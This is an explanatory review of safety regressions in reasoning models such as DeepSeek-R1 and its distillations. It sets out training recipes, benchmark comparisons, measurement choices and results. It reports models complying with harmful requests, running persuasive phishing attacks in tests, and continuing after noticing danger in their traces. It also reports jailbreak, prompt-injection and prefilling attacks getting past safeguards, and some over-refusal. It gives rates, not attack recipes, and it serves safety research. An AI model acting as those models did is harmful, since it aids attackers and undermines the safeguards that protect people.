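# Safety regressions in reasoning models and attacks on their reasoning traces

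## What a safety regression is and how reasoning models are trained

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out long working before it gives an answer. OpenAI's o1 series made these models widely known in 2024, and in January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model whose weights anyone can download. Reasoning models are far better than their predecessors at mathematics and programming. But since early 2025, a series of studies has found that openly released ones help with harmful requests more often than ordinary chat models do. The most frequent examples are R1 and the smaller models that DeepSeek made from its output. Many people had expected reasoning models to be safer. The usual reason, given in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026), is that a model that deliberates has a chance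 to recognize that a request is dangerous.

A safety regression occurs when one model, or one mode of a model, gives more harmful help than another it can fairly be compared with. Researchers usually measure it with an unsafe rate, the share of responses to harmful requests that a judge (a language model or classifier) labels as harmful help. Whether two models can fairly be compared depends on how their developers built them.

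All of these models begin as a base model, a network trained only to predict the next piece of text across a huge collection of documents. To turn it into a chat model, developers first use supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to imitate good responses to a set of requests. Reinforcement learning usually follows. The model writes several responses to a request, a scoring system rates them, and training makes the better-rated ones more likely. Refusal training is the part of this process that teaches the model to decline harmful requests, through example refusals or rewards.

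*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) defines chat models by their ability to follow harmless instructions and refuse harmful ones. In practice, the ability to refuse varies a lot. In *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, an official chat model from the French company Mistral, complied with about 70 percent of the requests in a benchmark of harmful requests. A model that already complies this often has few refusals that further training could remove.

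A reasoning model has the same kind of network as a chat model, but it is trained to write a reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, before its answer. Developers do this in two main ways. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program sets the reward by checking the model's answer, either comparing a number with the known solution or running code against tests. In distillation, developers train a weaker model to imitate traces that a stronger model wrote, which is a form of supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

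### How DeepSeek built R1

*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes the model's training in some detail. Training started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model with 671 billion parameters that DeepSeek had already used to make a chat model, DeepSeek-V3.

The first product was an experiment called R1-Zero. DeepSeek applied RLVR directly to the base model, with no SFT beforehand. A short template told the model to put its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another. One reward checked the answer and a second checked that the tags were in place. The algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the model write a group of answers to each question and scores each answer against the rest of its group:

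advantage = (reward of this answer − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the model writes 16 answers and 4 are correct, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely.

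GRPO also includes a KL penalty, a term that discourages the model from moving away from a reference copy of itself. DeepSeek periodically replaced the reference copy with the latest version of the model, because thousands of training steps carry the model a long way from its start. In a companion run on a 32-billion-parameter model, it did so every 400 steps. Because the reference copy keeps changing, the penalty slows the model's drift from its starting habits but doesn't limit how far it can eventually move.

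None of R1-Zero's rewards concerned harm. The training questions had checkable answers, so a refusal could only ever score zero on accuracy.

During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, a high school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 percent to above 70 percent. But its traces were hard to read and mixed languages, so DeepSeek built R1 in four stages.

1. **Cold start.** DeepSeek collected a few thousand long traces, many of them R1-Zero's own output, which human annotators and DeepSeek-V3 had cleaned up and put into a conversational first person. It fine-tuned V3-Base on them.
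2. **Reinforcement learning on reasoning.** This repeated the R1-Zero procedure, with an added reward for keeping the trace in one language.
3. **A second round of SFT.** DeepSeek had the stage-two model write several responses to each of a large set of reasoning problems and kept only the correct ones, about 600,000 in all. It added about 200,000 examples of writing, factual questions, translation and similar work, partly reused from the training data of the chat model V3. Then it went back to V3-Base and fine-tuned that on the whole set.
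4. **Reinforcement learning on everything.** Checkable problems kept their verifiable rewards. For other requests, separate reward models scored helpfulness and harmlessness.

The harmlessness reward in the fourth stage is the only explicit safety signal in the recipe, though the examples reused in the third stage may have carried over some of V3's refusals. DeepSeek trained the safety reward model on 106,000 prompts with safe or unsafe labels, and used 12,000 harmlessness questions in the reinforcement learning. Helpfulness was scored on the final answer alone, but harmlessness was scored on the whole response, including the trace. DeepSeek used these preference-based rewards only in the last 400 steps of the stage. Even so, it blames them for a lower score on a Chinese test of factual knowledge, where R1 had begun to decline some questions.

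The third stage starts again from V3-Base, so R1 was built from the same base model as the chat model V3, not from V3 itself. R1 therefore cannot have lost refusals that only V3 had learned. It got its own safety training at the very end.

### Where the distillations came from

DeepSeek also released six smaller models, the R1 distillations. It made them by fine-tuning existing open models from Alibaba's Qwen family and Meta's Llama family on the roughly 800,000 examples from the third stage. It used only SFT, for two to three passes over the data. The appendix to *DeepSeek-R1* lists the model each one started from.

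| Distillation | Starting model | Kind of starting model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | base (mathematics) |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | base (mathematics) |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Qwen2.5-14B | base |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | base |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | base |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | chat |

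Five of the six models started from base models that had no refusal training, so it is wrong to say that learning to reason removed their safety training. Only the 70-billion-parameter Llama model started with refusal training that it could lose.

DeepSeek generated the distilled models' reasoning examples with the model from the second stage, before it added the harmlessness reward. The small models therefore imitated a version of R1 that had not yet been through its safety stage. About 78 percent of their training data was mathematics, code, science and logic. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) also finds no record of safety-specific training for the distilled models. Weak refusals are roughly what one would expect from this training, whether or not reasoning itself affects safety.

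The literature often misidentifies the models that reasoning models were trained from. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, write that current reasoning models all grew out of well-trained chat models, but DeepSeek's own list of starting models contradicts this. *STAR-1* (2025) compares five of DeepSeek's distillations, from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, with the safety-trained Instruct versions of their source models. The Instruct models are a reasonable benchmark for how safe a model of that size can be, but none of the five distillations was trained from one. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, report a harmful score of 16.7 for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen chat model and 60.4 after reasoning training. That difference is a loss of safety if the reasoning model was fine-tuned from the chat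 model. DeepSeek's distillation of the same size started from the base version, so comparing its score with the chat model's would only show how much two models trained from the same base differ.

### Which comparisons can show a regression

Studies of reasoning-model safety make four kinds of comparison, and they support very different conclusions.

One comparison is between a reasoning model and a chat model built from the same base model. V3 and R1 are such a pair. In DeepSeek's in-house test, 17.6 percent of V3's responses were unsafe, compared with 25.2 percent of R1's. OLMo 3, a family of models with a public training recipe, allows a cleaner comparison because its Instruct and Think branches start from one base model and go through stages with the same names. But the branches differ in training data and objectives, as Latif and colleagues point out. A gap between them therefore shows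 that one recipe produced more harmful help than the other, but not which part of the recipe was responsible.

The evidence is stronger when the reasoning model was trained from the chat model it is compared with, because the comparison then shows the same model before and after reasoning training. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) makes this comparison in its main experiments, which fine-tune safety-trained Qwen2.5-Instruct models on 10,000 distilled reasoning examples. A keyword search flagged only 146 of those examples, nearly all of them chemistry or science problems that mention ricin, so harmful instructions in the training data are unlikely to explain any loss of refusals.

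Another comparison runs the same model with thinking switched on and then off, which Alibaba's Qwen3 models allow. Because both runs use the same weights, the comparison isolates the effect of writing a trace from any difference in training. However, it can't detect damage that affects both modes. If reasoning training had halved a model's refusals in both modes, the two runs would show no difference.

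Comparing the same model with thinking on and off can also overturn a result. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026), a study of emotional support, originally claimed that reasoning training made models worse at warm restraint. It based this on o1, o3 and R1 scoring below a different set of chat models. It retracted the claim after eleven such on-off comparisons found no effect.

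The remaining kind of comparison, between models from different companies, cannot show a regression. In *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models*, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found a large safety gap between the R1 models and OpenAI's o3-mini. But o3-mini is also a reasoning model, so the presence of reasoning can't explain the gap.

Comparisons across companies can just as easily overstate the safety benefits of reasoning. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) ranked 32 models, and the three safest were all reasoning models: OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B, and Alibaba's Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking. The paper attributes their safety to their built-in reasoning. But OpenAI had also trained GPT-OSS to recall and apply a written safety policy in its reasoning traces, a method called deliberative alignment, and the ranking doesn't show how much of the effect came from that training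 rather than from reasoning itself. The ranking does show that reasoning models are not necessarily less safe than chat models.

### Never learned, forgotten or overridden

A model that helps with a harmful request may never have learned to refuse it. It may have learned to refuse but lost that behavior when later training changed the weights that produced it. Or the weights may still be able to produce the refusal, but something in the reasoning trace overrides it, such as a focus on finishing the task or an innocent purpose the model made up for the request. The rate of unsafe responses doesn't distinguish these cases, but they need different fixes. A developer has to teach a refusal the model never learned, but may only need to protect one that gets overridden.

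"Never learned" needs a qualification, because base models do refuse some harmful requests. *Base LLMs refuse too* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) tested three base models on 100 harmful requests and found that they refused 48 percent on average, against 90 percent for the matching chat models. Arditi and colleagues, by contrast, state flatly that base models do not refuse such requests. The 48 percent figure comes from counting stock opening phrases such as "I cannot", and it changes considerably with small changes to the prompt. Part of the explanation may be that recent pretraining data contain ChatGPT's refusals, or that developers filter those data for safety. This can't be the full explanation, because the oldest of the three models, LLaMA 1 7B, refused about half the requests although its web data predate ChatGPT. So a distilled model that began as a base model may have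 had some weak habit of refusing, though not one that anyone had trained in and tested, and 800,000 examples of answering the question could have weakened it further.

Refusal counts alone can't distinguish the three cases. To show forgetting, a researcher needs a model that refused before its reasoning training. Showing overriding requires restoring refusals without retraining, for example by switching thinking off.

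Another method is to intervene on the model's internal activity. Arditi and colleagues took the average difference between a chat model's activity on harmful and on harmless instructions and called it the refusal direction. Adding it makes the model refuse, and removing it makes the model comply. Kissane and colleagues did the same to base models, which nobody had trained to refuse, and raised their refusal rate above 88 percent. So if adding the direction makes a reasoning model refuse, that alone cannot show whether the model had learned to refuse and was overridden or had never learned. Distinguishing the two requires knowing the model's history.

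### The argument under test

The case against reasoning models comes in four claims:

1. Reasoning models give more harmful help than fair comparators.
2. Reasoning training causes the difference.
3. Refusals that the models had learned earlier are lost in the process.
4. The trace itself opens a new route for attack.

People often claim together that reasoning models give more harmful help than their chat siblings, that reasoning training causes this, and that the training removes refusals the models once had, but evidence for one claim may not support the next. A gap between siblings supports the first claim but is weak evidence of cause, because the chat sibling may have had more safety training. Testing for cause requires experiments that add reasoning training and keep everything else as constant as possible. Even a causal effect would not show that refusals were lost, since reasoning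 training could make a model more capable, and its harmful answers more detailed, without affecting its refusals, or it could override refusals that remain intact. The claim about lost refusals also applies only to models that had them, which excludes five of the six R1 distillations, the models that appear most often in the evidence.

The claim about attacks differs from the other three because it concerns deliberate attempts to manipulate a model's reasoning rather than the risks of ordinary use. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) make the same distinction in their survey, *Safety in Large Reasoning Models*. A model generates its answer from all the text before it, including its own trace. An attacker who can insert text that passes for part of the trace may therefore steer the answer, even in a model that refuses every direct harmful request. Some commercial services let users write the opening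 of the model's response, and *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* singles out that feature as a safety risk.

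## DeepSeek-R1 and its distillations compared with chat models

Only two of DeepSeek's reasoning models have an obvious chat model for comparison. R1 can be compared with V3, and the 70-billion-parameter distillation with Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, the model it started from. In *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models*, Zhou and colleagues tested both pairs, along with OpenAI's o3-mini.

Their harmful requests came from four tests. AirBench has 5,694 prompts covering 314 categories of risk, which its developers took from government regulations and company policies. The other three tests belong to CyberSecEval, a suite of security tests:

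- The MITRE test has 377 requests for help with cyberattacks, one for each technique in a standard catalogue.
- The code interpreter test has 500 requests to a model that can write and run code, such as requests to run something malicious or to break out of its restricted environment.
- The spear phishing test has 200 conversations in which the model's task is to trick another model, playing the victim, into giving up information or running malware.

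GPT-4o judged the responses. On the first three tests, it counted a response as safe if nothing in it would help the requester. It counted a phishing conversation as safe only if the model never attempted the attack. The table gives safety rates, the percentage of responses judged safe.

| Test | Llama 3.3 | Llama distillation | V3 | R1 | o3-mini |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AirBench | 52.9 | 46.0 | 38.8 | 51.6 | 70.1 |
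| MITRE | 27.1 | 22.3 | 14.6 | 7.4 | 80.9 |
| Code interpreter | 70.4 | 43.2 | 82.2 | 49.6 | 95.4 |
| Spear phishing | 4.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 95.0 |

The Llama distillation did worse than Llama on all four tests. Its score fell by 7 points on AirBench, 5 on MITRE and 27 on the code interpreter test. On phishing, the score could barely fall, because Llama itself held back in only 8 of 200 conversations. These results compare the same model before and after distillation, so they are good evidence of a regression on these requests.

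R1 was 13 points safer than V3 on AirBench, but 7 points less safe on MITRE and 33 points less safe on the code interpreter test. Both models attempted the attack in every phishing conversation, so that test doesn't show which is safer.

Whether V3 or R1 is safer overall depends on how the four tests are weighted. If each test counts equally, V3 averages 33.9 percent and R1 27.2 percent, so R1 looks like a regression. If each prompt counts equally, R1 comes out ahead, 47.5 percent to 39.5, because AirBench supplies most of the prompts. Neither mixture resembles what people ask a model, so there isn't much reason to prefer one average to the other.

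### Why the kind of request matters

The safety gaps also vary by category within each test. On AirBench, Llama was more than 20 points safer than its R1 distillation in categories such as security risks and operational misuse, but 11 points less safe on hate and toxicity. On the code interpreter test, R1 fell furthest behind V3 on social engineering, by more than 50 points.

One plausible explanation is that R1 refuses the kinds of requests its safety training covered. That training used a reward model trained on responses labeled safe or unsafe. If the prompts for those responses were mostly ordinary questions on sensitive subjects, R1 would have learned to refuse many AirBench prompts without learning much about harmful programming tasks. Most of its other training rewarded it for completing technical tasks correctly. Zhou and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and DeepSeek's training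 prompts are not public.

The judging rule may also have contributed. A response counted as safe if it contained nothing useful to the requester, so a model could score as safe by attempting a harmful task and failing. A more capable model would look less safe even if it refused just as often. This probably matters more for cyberattacks than for hate speech, which takes little skill to write. The rule is unlikely to explain the whole 33-point gap on the code interpreter test, because V3 also writes code well.

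A second comparison of R1 with V3 shows how much the overall result can depend on one type of request. In *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025) gave both models 200 requests from HarmBench, a widely used collection of harmful instructions. Llama-Guard, Meta's classifier for unsafe text, flagged 30.0 percent of R1's responses and 18.0 percent of V3's. The published percentages for each category correspond to the following counts.

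| Category | Requests | Harmful, V3 | Harmful, R1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chemical and biological weapons, drugs | 28 | 1 | 13 |
| Cybercrime | 40 | 14 | 17 |
| Harassment | 19 | 1 | 1 |
| Illegal activity | 58 | 2 | 7 |
| Misinformation | 34 | 17 | 20 |
| General harm | 21 | 1 | 2 |
| All | 200 | 36 | 60 |

R1 gave 24 more harmful responses than V3, and half of the difference came from the 28 requests about chemical and biological weapons and drugs. On the other 172 requests, the harmful response rates were 27 percent for R1 and 20 percent for V3, which is weak evidence of a difference. The chemistry and biology result is much stronger evidence, and it concerns some of the most dangerous requests in the set.

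Marjanović and colleagues also ran two small chat models on the same requests. Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct gave one harmful response in 200, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave 27. With V3 included, the chat models' rates of harmful responses ranged from 0.5 to 18.0 percent, a wider spread than the 12 points between V3 and R1. How a developer trains a model to refuse therefore seems to matter at least as much as whether the model reasons. Marjanović and colleagues call R1's result unsurprising, because the model had not had extensive safety training.

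R1 also gave more unsafe responses than V3 in DeepSeek's in-house test. So R1 does worse than V3 on two general collections of harmful requests and on two cybersecurity tests, but better on AirBench, the largest collection. On balance, this supports a regression from V3 to R1, but the regression is uneven, and any single figure for it depends mostly on the choice of test.

### Reasoning models under attack

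All of these results come from fairly plain harmful requests. Zhou and colleagues found the opposite pattern with jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to get past a model's refusals. On 810 jailbreak prompts from the WildGuard dataset, attacks succeeded 82.1 percent of the time against Llama and 74.6 percent against the R1 distillation based on it. They succeeded 84.6 percent of the time against V3 and 73.9 percent against R1. Both reasoning models resisted better than their chat counterparts, although none of the four resisted well. The Llama comparison contradicts the paper's conclusion that the distillation was less safe in every safety test.

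Zhou and colleagues noticed that the reasoning models sometimes identified the danger in the trace and then gave a fairly safe answer, which may explain part of the advantage. They also found traces in which R1 identified the danger but continued anyway, or dropped its concern because of the jailbreak.

The reasoning models were more vulnerable than the chat models to prompt injection, in which someone adds instructions to a model's input to override the ones it should follow. Over 251 cases, the attack succeeded 39.0 percent of the time against the distillation, compared with 25.1 percent against Llama, and 40.2 percent of the time against R1, compared with 34.3 percent against V3. Almost all of the difference came from direct injections, where the user supplies the hostile instruction. When the instruction was hidden in other material the model had to process, all four open models failed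 at similar rates, between 58 and 62 percent.

The HarmBench study shows that a model's behavior on plain requests can be a poor guide to its behavior under attack. Gemma was by far the safest of the four models on plain requests, but when Marjanović and colleagues repeated the requests as jailbreaks, its rate of harmful responses rose from 0.5 to 73.0 percent, slightly above R1's. R1's rate rose from 30.0 to 72.5 percent, V3's from 18.0 to 66.0 percent, and the small Llama model's from 13.5 to 76.0 percent.

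The best-known early figure about R1 comes from the networking company Cisco, which reported in January 2025 that R1 had failed to block any of 50 HarmBench prompts, a 100 percent attack success rate. Cisco used an automated jailbreaking method, so the figure describes R1 under attack. Marjanović and colleagues found that 70 percent of R1's responses to plain HarmBench requests were safe. Cisco's figure also can't show a regression without V3's score under the same attack.

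### More useful answers and less safe traces

An unsafe rate counts a vague harmful answer the same as a working plan, so Zhou and colleagues measured how useful the unsafe answers were to the person asking. They took the AirBench prompts on which both models in a pair had given unsafe answers and scored those answers with two reward models, which are trained to rate qualities such as helpfulness. R1 and the Llama distillation both scored higher than their chat counterparts and usually gave more detailed and better organized answers.

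Comparing the models only on prompts that both answered unsafely is a good design, because it separates how useful their harmful help is from how often they give it. The scoring is the weak point, because if a reward model gives higher scores to long, well-formatted text, it will rate a detailed answer highly whether or not the details would work.

In the phishing test, another model also graded each attacker's skill from 0 to 5, averaging its scores for persuasion, building rapport and argument. V3 scored 2.17 and R1 2.89, while Llama scored 1.61 and its distillation 1.96. R1 gained most in persuasion, scoring 3.78 to V3's 2.58. V3 and R1 both attacked every time, so their unsafe rates on this test were identical, but R1 was more dangerous because its attacks were more skilled. Reasoning training can evidently make a model's help more harmful even when it doesn't reduce refusals.

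The traces bring a further problem. Users of R1 can read its trace, so harmful content there reaches them even if the final answer is a refusal. When Zhou and colleagues put traces and answers through the same judge, the traces were less safe in every comparison:

| Test | Llama distillation, answer | Llama distillation, trace | R1, answer | R1, trace |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AirBench | 46.0 | 40.4 | 51.6 | 48.5 |
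| MITRE | 22.3 | 20.2 | 7.4 | 4.8 |
| Code interpreter | 43.2 | 35.0 | 49.6 | 38.9 |

These are again the percentages that the judge labeled safe. The gap was widest on the jailbreak prompts, at 13 to 14 points for both models.

Zhou and colleagues describe two ways a trace can be less safe than the final answer. Sometimes the model works through the harmful request and concludes only near the end that it should refuse, after the trace has already included useful material. In other cases the model identifies the problem early and looks for a harmless version of the task, mentioning some general information along the way. For example, one trace about evading plagiarism checkers turned into advice on legitimate paraphrasing. The judge could mark both kinds of trace as unsafe, but only the first gives the requester much help.

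Reasoning adds this risk, because a chat model has no trace to leak. A developer can reduce it by hiding the trace or showing only a summary. Neither works once the weights are public, because anyone who runs the model can read everything it writes.

### What the gap with o3-mini shows

Zhou and colleagues found the largest differences between o3-mini and all the open models. On the MITRE test, o3-mini gave safe responses 80.9 percent of the time and R1 7.4 percent. In the phishing test, o3-mini attempted an attack in only 5 percent of conversations and sometimes stopped partway through after detecting that it was carrying one out.

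This gap is not evidence that reasoning makes models unsafe, because o3-mini also writes a reasoning trace. V3 and Llama, which don't reason in this way, were also far behind o3-mini on most of the tests. OpenAI's safety work sets o3-mini apart. OpenAI trained its o-series with deliberative alignment, the method it later used for GPT-OSS, whereas R1 had a harmlessness reward in its last training stage. Zhou and colleagues had no chat model built from the same base as o3-mini, so they couldn't test whether o3-mini is less safe than such a model would have been.

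On 250 harmless prompts that superficially resemble harmful ones, o3-mini complied fully with 92.8 percent, compared with 96.0 percent for R1 and 98.0 percent for V3, so it did not achieve its safety score by refusing everything. It over-refused more than the other two models, but this gap is small compared with the difference in safety. Some of R1's refusals were odd. When asked a nonsense question about why purple carrots should not get visas for the United States, it responded with a statement about China's commitment to equality.

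A comparison with a commercial service reflects more than differences in safety training. In *o3-mini vs DeepSeek-R1*, Arrieta, Ugarte and colleagues (2025) tested o3-mini and the Llama distillation of DeepSeek-R1, because R1 itself was too large for their hardware. They used 1,260 harmful prompts that varied in subject, writing style and persuasion technique, and confirmed by hand that 1.2 percent of o3-mini's responses were unsafe, compared with 12.0 percent of the distillation's. A test for regression would have compared the distillation with Llama 3.3.

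OpenAI's service also rejected 565 of the prompts, or 44.8 percent, with a policy warning, apparently before they reached o3-mini. Arrieta and colleagues counted these rejections as safe responses and acknowledge that they were testing OpenAI's whole system. Among the 695 prompts that seem to have reached the model, the unsafe rate was 2.2 percent. Even that rate may understate how often o3-mini responds unsafely, if the filter caught the prompts the model would have handled worst.

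The filter doesn't explain the whole difference. The same team had earlier run the prompts on two OpenAI chat models, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, before OpenAI's service had the filter. The automatic judge flagged 59 of GPT-4's responses and 79 of GPT-4o's, compared with 161 of the distillation's. OpenAI's models were safer than DeepSeek's even without the filter, and whether or not they produced a long trace.

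DeepSeek similarly distinguishes between a model and the system around it. In its own safety report, it rates R1 alone as moderately safe, comparable to the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, and rates it higher when combined with an external risk-control system. The higher rating applies to DeepSeek's own service. Someone who downloads R1 gets only the model, so the model-only rating is the relevant one for most of the studies here, and it is broadly consistent with their findings.

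DeepSeek is unusual in having published such results. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), the research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 releases by nine leading Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, and could match a published safety result to only 31. Only nine of those results were available by the time the model launched. The companies may have run other tests privately, but for most open Chinese models, outsiders have to make any comparison between a reasoning model and its chat counterpart.

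### Where the successors stand in 2026

R1 is now nearly two years old, and its successors are much better at refusing plain harmful requests. In May 2026, the safety research organization FAR.AI tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro with requests about terrorism, cyberattacks, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) reports that the model refused every direct request, but that three different attacks each succeeded at least 98 percent of the time in every subject area. One of these attacks had been public since the previous version of the model and still worked unchanged. The attacks left the model's abilities in biology, chemistry and programming almost intact, so its answers were detailed and competent.

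Six months later, FAR.AI found the same pattern in the Chinese company Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open-weight model. Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) report in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* that the model complied with 0.3 percent of harmful requests when asked directly and up to 99.4 percent under attack.

Developers can therefore improve how well a model refuses plain requests without improving how well it refuses under attack. Critics of R1 said it often helped people who simply asked. That criticism would not apply to V4-Pro or Kimi K3.1 Pro on the subjects FAR.AI tested. These tests can't show whether reasoning contributes to the models' remaining weakness under attack, because they include no chat model built from the same base.

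Good behavior on plain requests also depends on the setting. On December 3, 2026, the evaluation company Arena published a safety ranking of 15 open-weight models working as agents, using tools to carry out tasks. According to *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, Arena selected 735 dangerous requests from 180,000 real conversations, covering cyberattacks, fraud and invasions of privacy. It ran each request five times per model in an offline environment, and other models scored the results.

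The models complied in about 15 percent of runs on average. Inkling 2 Small, from the American company Thinking Machines, had the lowest rate at 3.6 percent, followed by Kimi K3.1 Pro at 8.4 percent. MiniMax's M3.1 Flash had the highest, at 44.2 percent. Kimi's rate was many times the 0.3 percent that FAR.AI had measured, without any jailbreak. Both the requests and the setting differed, so it's unclear how much of the increase came from giving the model tools. The models complied more often with requests involving fraud (18.9 percent) than with those involving cyberattacks (11.6 percent).

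A single unsafe rate also understates how many requests a model may comply with when asked repeatedly. Arena ran each request five times. Counting a request as a failure if the model complied in any run raised the average unsafe rate from 15 to 28.8 percent, and M3.1 Flash's from 44.2 to 68.3 percent. If M3.1 Flash had been equally likely to comply with every request, about 95 percent of them would have failed at least once. Its failures were therefore concentrated on certain requests, while it consistently refused others.

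凤凰网 also reports that models that began by using a tool went on to comply 26.9 percent of the time, compared with 2.1 percent for those that began by writing text. It is unclear whether stopping to think makes an agent safer, because a model that is going to refuse doesn't need a tool and will naturally begin with text. In 29.5 percent of cases, a model took some action before refusing.

A joint evaluation by the British and American government AI institutes found a similar gap in an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K3. The American standards agency NIST reports that the model's safeguards did not stop it from helping to develop cyber exploits as an agent.

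Newer benchmarks try to measure several of these properties at once. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), published on December 1, introduced a Safety Index that combines four public tests with one of the company's own, which checks whether refusals hold under common attacks. The score is a weighted average of how often a model refuses harmful requests and how often it answers harmless ones of the same type, with more weight on refusals. Including the harmless requests keeps a model from scoring well by refusing everything. For now the index covers only harms that nearly everyone condemns and leaves out areas such as bias and privacy, where the right response depends more on judgment or context.

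A combined score can hide both near-perfect refusal of plain requests and near-total failure under attack, as with V4-Pro and Kimi K3.1 Pro, because it averages the two. The index also has the same problem as the o3-mini comparison. Artificial Analysis runs open-weight models locally without safety classifiers, but it tests proprietary models through their developers' own services, including any filters. This setup realistically reflects what a determined user would face, but it is less suitable for finding out whether reasoning training weakened a model's refusals, which requires comparing the models themselves.

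## Comparisons that isolate the effect of reasoning

A reasoning model writes a trace before its answer, and sometimes it never reaches the answer. A researcher comparing a model with and without reasoning therefore has to decide which text the judge will read and how to handle missing answers. These decisions can change a result as much as reasoning itself does.

Latif and colleagues described the options in their audit and then applied them to two of the comparisons described earlier: Qwen3 with thinking on and off, and the Instruct and Think branches of OLMo 3.

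### Three versions of the unsafe rate

Let x be a harmful request and z a piece of text. The judge's label h(x, z) is 1 if z gives substantive help with x, and 0 otherwise. Let a be 1 if a response contains a final answer and 0 if it doesn't. A response can then be labeled in three ways:

- on the answer alone: h(x, answer)
- on either part: the larger of h(x, trace) and a × h(x, answer)
- on the whole response: h(x, trace and answer together), in a single judgment

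The unsafe rate R is the expected value of the chosen label, over requests x drawn from a test collection D and responses y from a model with weights θ:

R(θ) = E[label(x, y)], with x drawn from D and y from the model

With n requests and one response to each, the estimates are simple fractions:

answer-level rate = unsafe answers / answers recorded

either-part rate = responses with an unsafe trace or answer / n

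whole-response rate = responses judged unsafe as a whole / n

coverage = answers recorded / n

The answer-level rate suits a service that hides its traces, and the other two suit an open model whose users can read everything. The answer-level rate can exceed the whole-response rate, even though the whole response includes the answer, because the two labels come from separate calls to the judge, which can disagree. Latif and colleagues collected 1,600 responses from VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model from the Chinese company Weibo. In 41 of them, the judge labeled the answer unsafe on its own but safe as part of the whole response. The answer-level rate was 16.6 percent and the whole-response rate was 15.4 percent.

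VibeThinker-3B also shows why coverage, the share of prompts that get an answer, matters. The audit gave it 1,200 prompts from AILuminate, a public safety benchmark. It produced an answer to 765 of them (63.8 percent), and the judge found 140 of those answers unsafe, an answer-level rate of 18.3 percent. Across all 1,200 prompts, the rate is 11.7 percent if the 435 missing answers count as safe and 47.9 percent if they all count as unsafe.

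The answers were missing because the model got stuck in its reasoning trace, not because it refused. Of the unfinished responses, 87 percent contained a passage repeated at least three times. The median unfinished response was about 58,000 characters long, compared with 4,300 for responses that finished. The likely cause is that the audit always chose the most probable next token, which can trap a model in a loop. When Latif and colleagues sampled tokens at random instead, on a smaller set of prompts, the same model answered 97.1 percent of the time.

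So the 11.7 percent figure counts the model's breakdowns in its favor. The 18.3 percent figure is a better measure, but it covers only the prompts on which the model finished, and those may not be typical. Every other model in the audit had coverage of at least 94 percent, so this problem hardly affects the comparisons below.

### Turning thinking on and off in Qwen3

Latif and colleagues tested Qwen3 at four sizes on the AILuminate prompts and 436 prompts from SORRY-Bench, a collection of harmful requests in 44 categories. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 judged the responses to both sets. As a check, Llama Guard 2 also judged the AILuminate responses, and SORRY-Bench's own judge scored how often the model fulfilled its requests. The table gives the percentage of responses that each judge counted as unsafe or as fulfilling the request.

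| Qwen3 size | Haiku 4.5, off | Haiku 4.5, on | Llama Guard 2, off | Llama Guard 2, on | SORRY-Bench judge, off | SORRY-Bench judge, on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6B | 47.1 | 52.8 | 20.1 | 33.3 | 68.8 | 82.8 |
| 1.7B | 31.7 | 40.8 | 9.3 | 21.8 | 50.6 | 72.8 |
| 4B | 16.4 | 18.9 | 4.3 | 10.1 | 31.3 | 53.2 |
| 8B | 18.3 | 20.0 | 3.6 | 9.1 | 37.1 | 58.6 |

Thinking raised the rate in all twelve comparisons. Latif and colleagues used a McNemar test to check whether the difference in Haiku's labels could be due to chance. The test uses only the prompts that got different labels in the two modes, and measures whether they split more unevenly than coin flips would. The increase was clearly significant at the three smaller sizes but narrowly missed the usual 0.05 threshold at 8B (p = 0.0535).

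The direction of the effect is the same across the judges, but its size differs. At 8B, thinking added 1.7 points with Haiku as the judge and 21.5 with SORRY-Bench's judge. Part of this gap may come from differences in the text they scored. When Latif and colleagues later tested reworded requests, SORRY-Bench's judge scored the raw output, including the reasoning trace, for many of them. If it also did so here, outputs from the thinking mode contained more text that could be scored as a failure.

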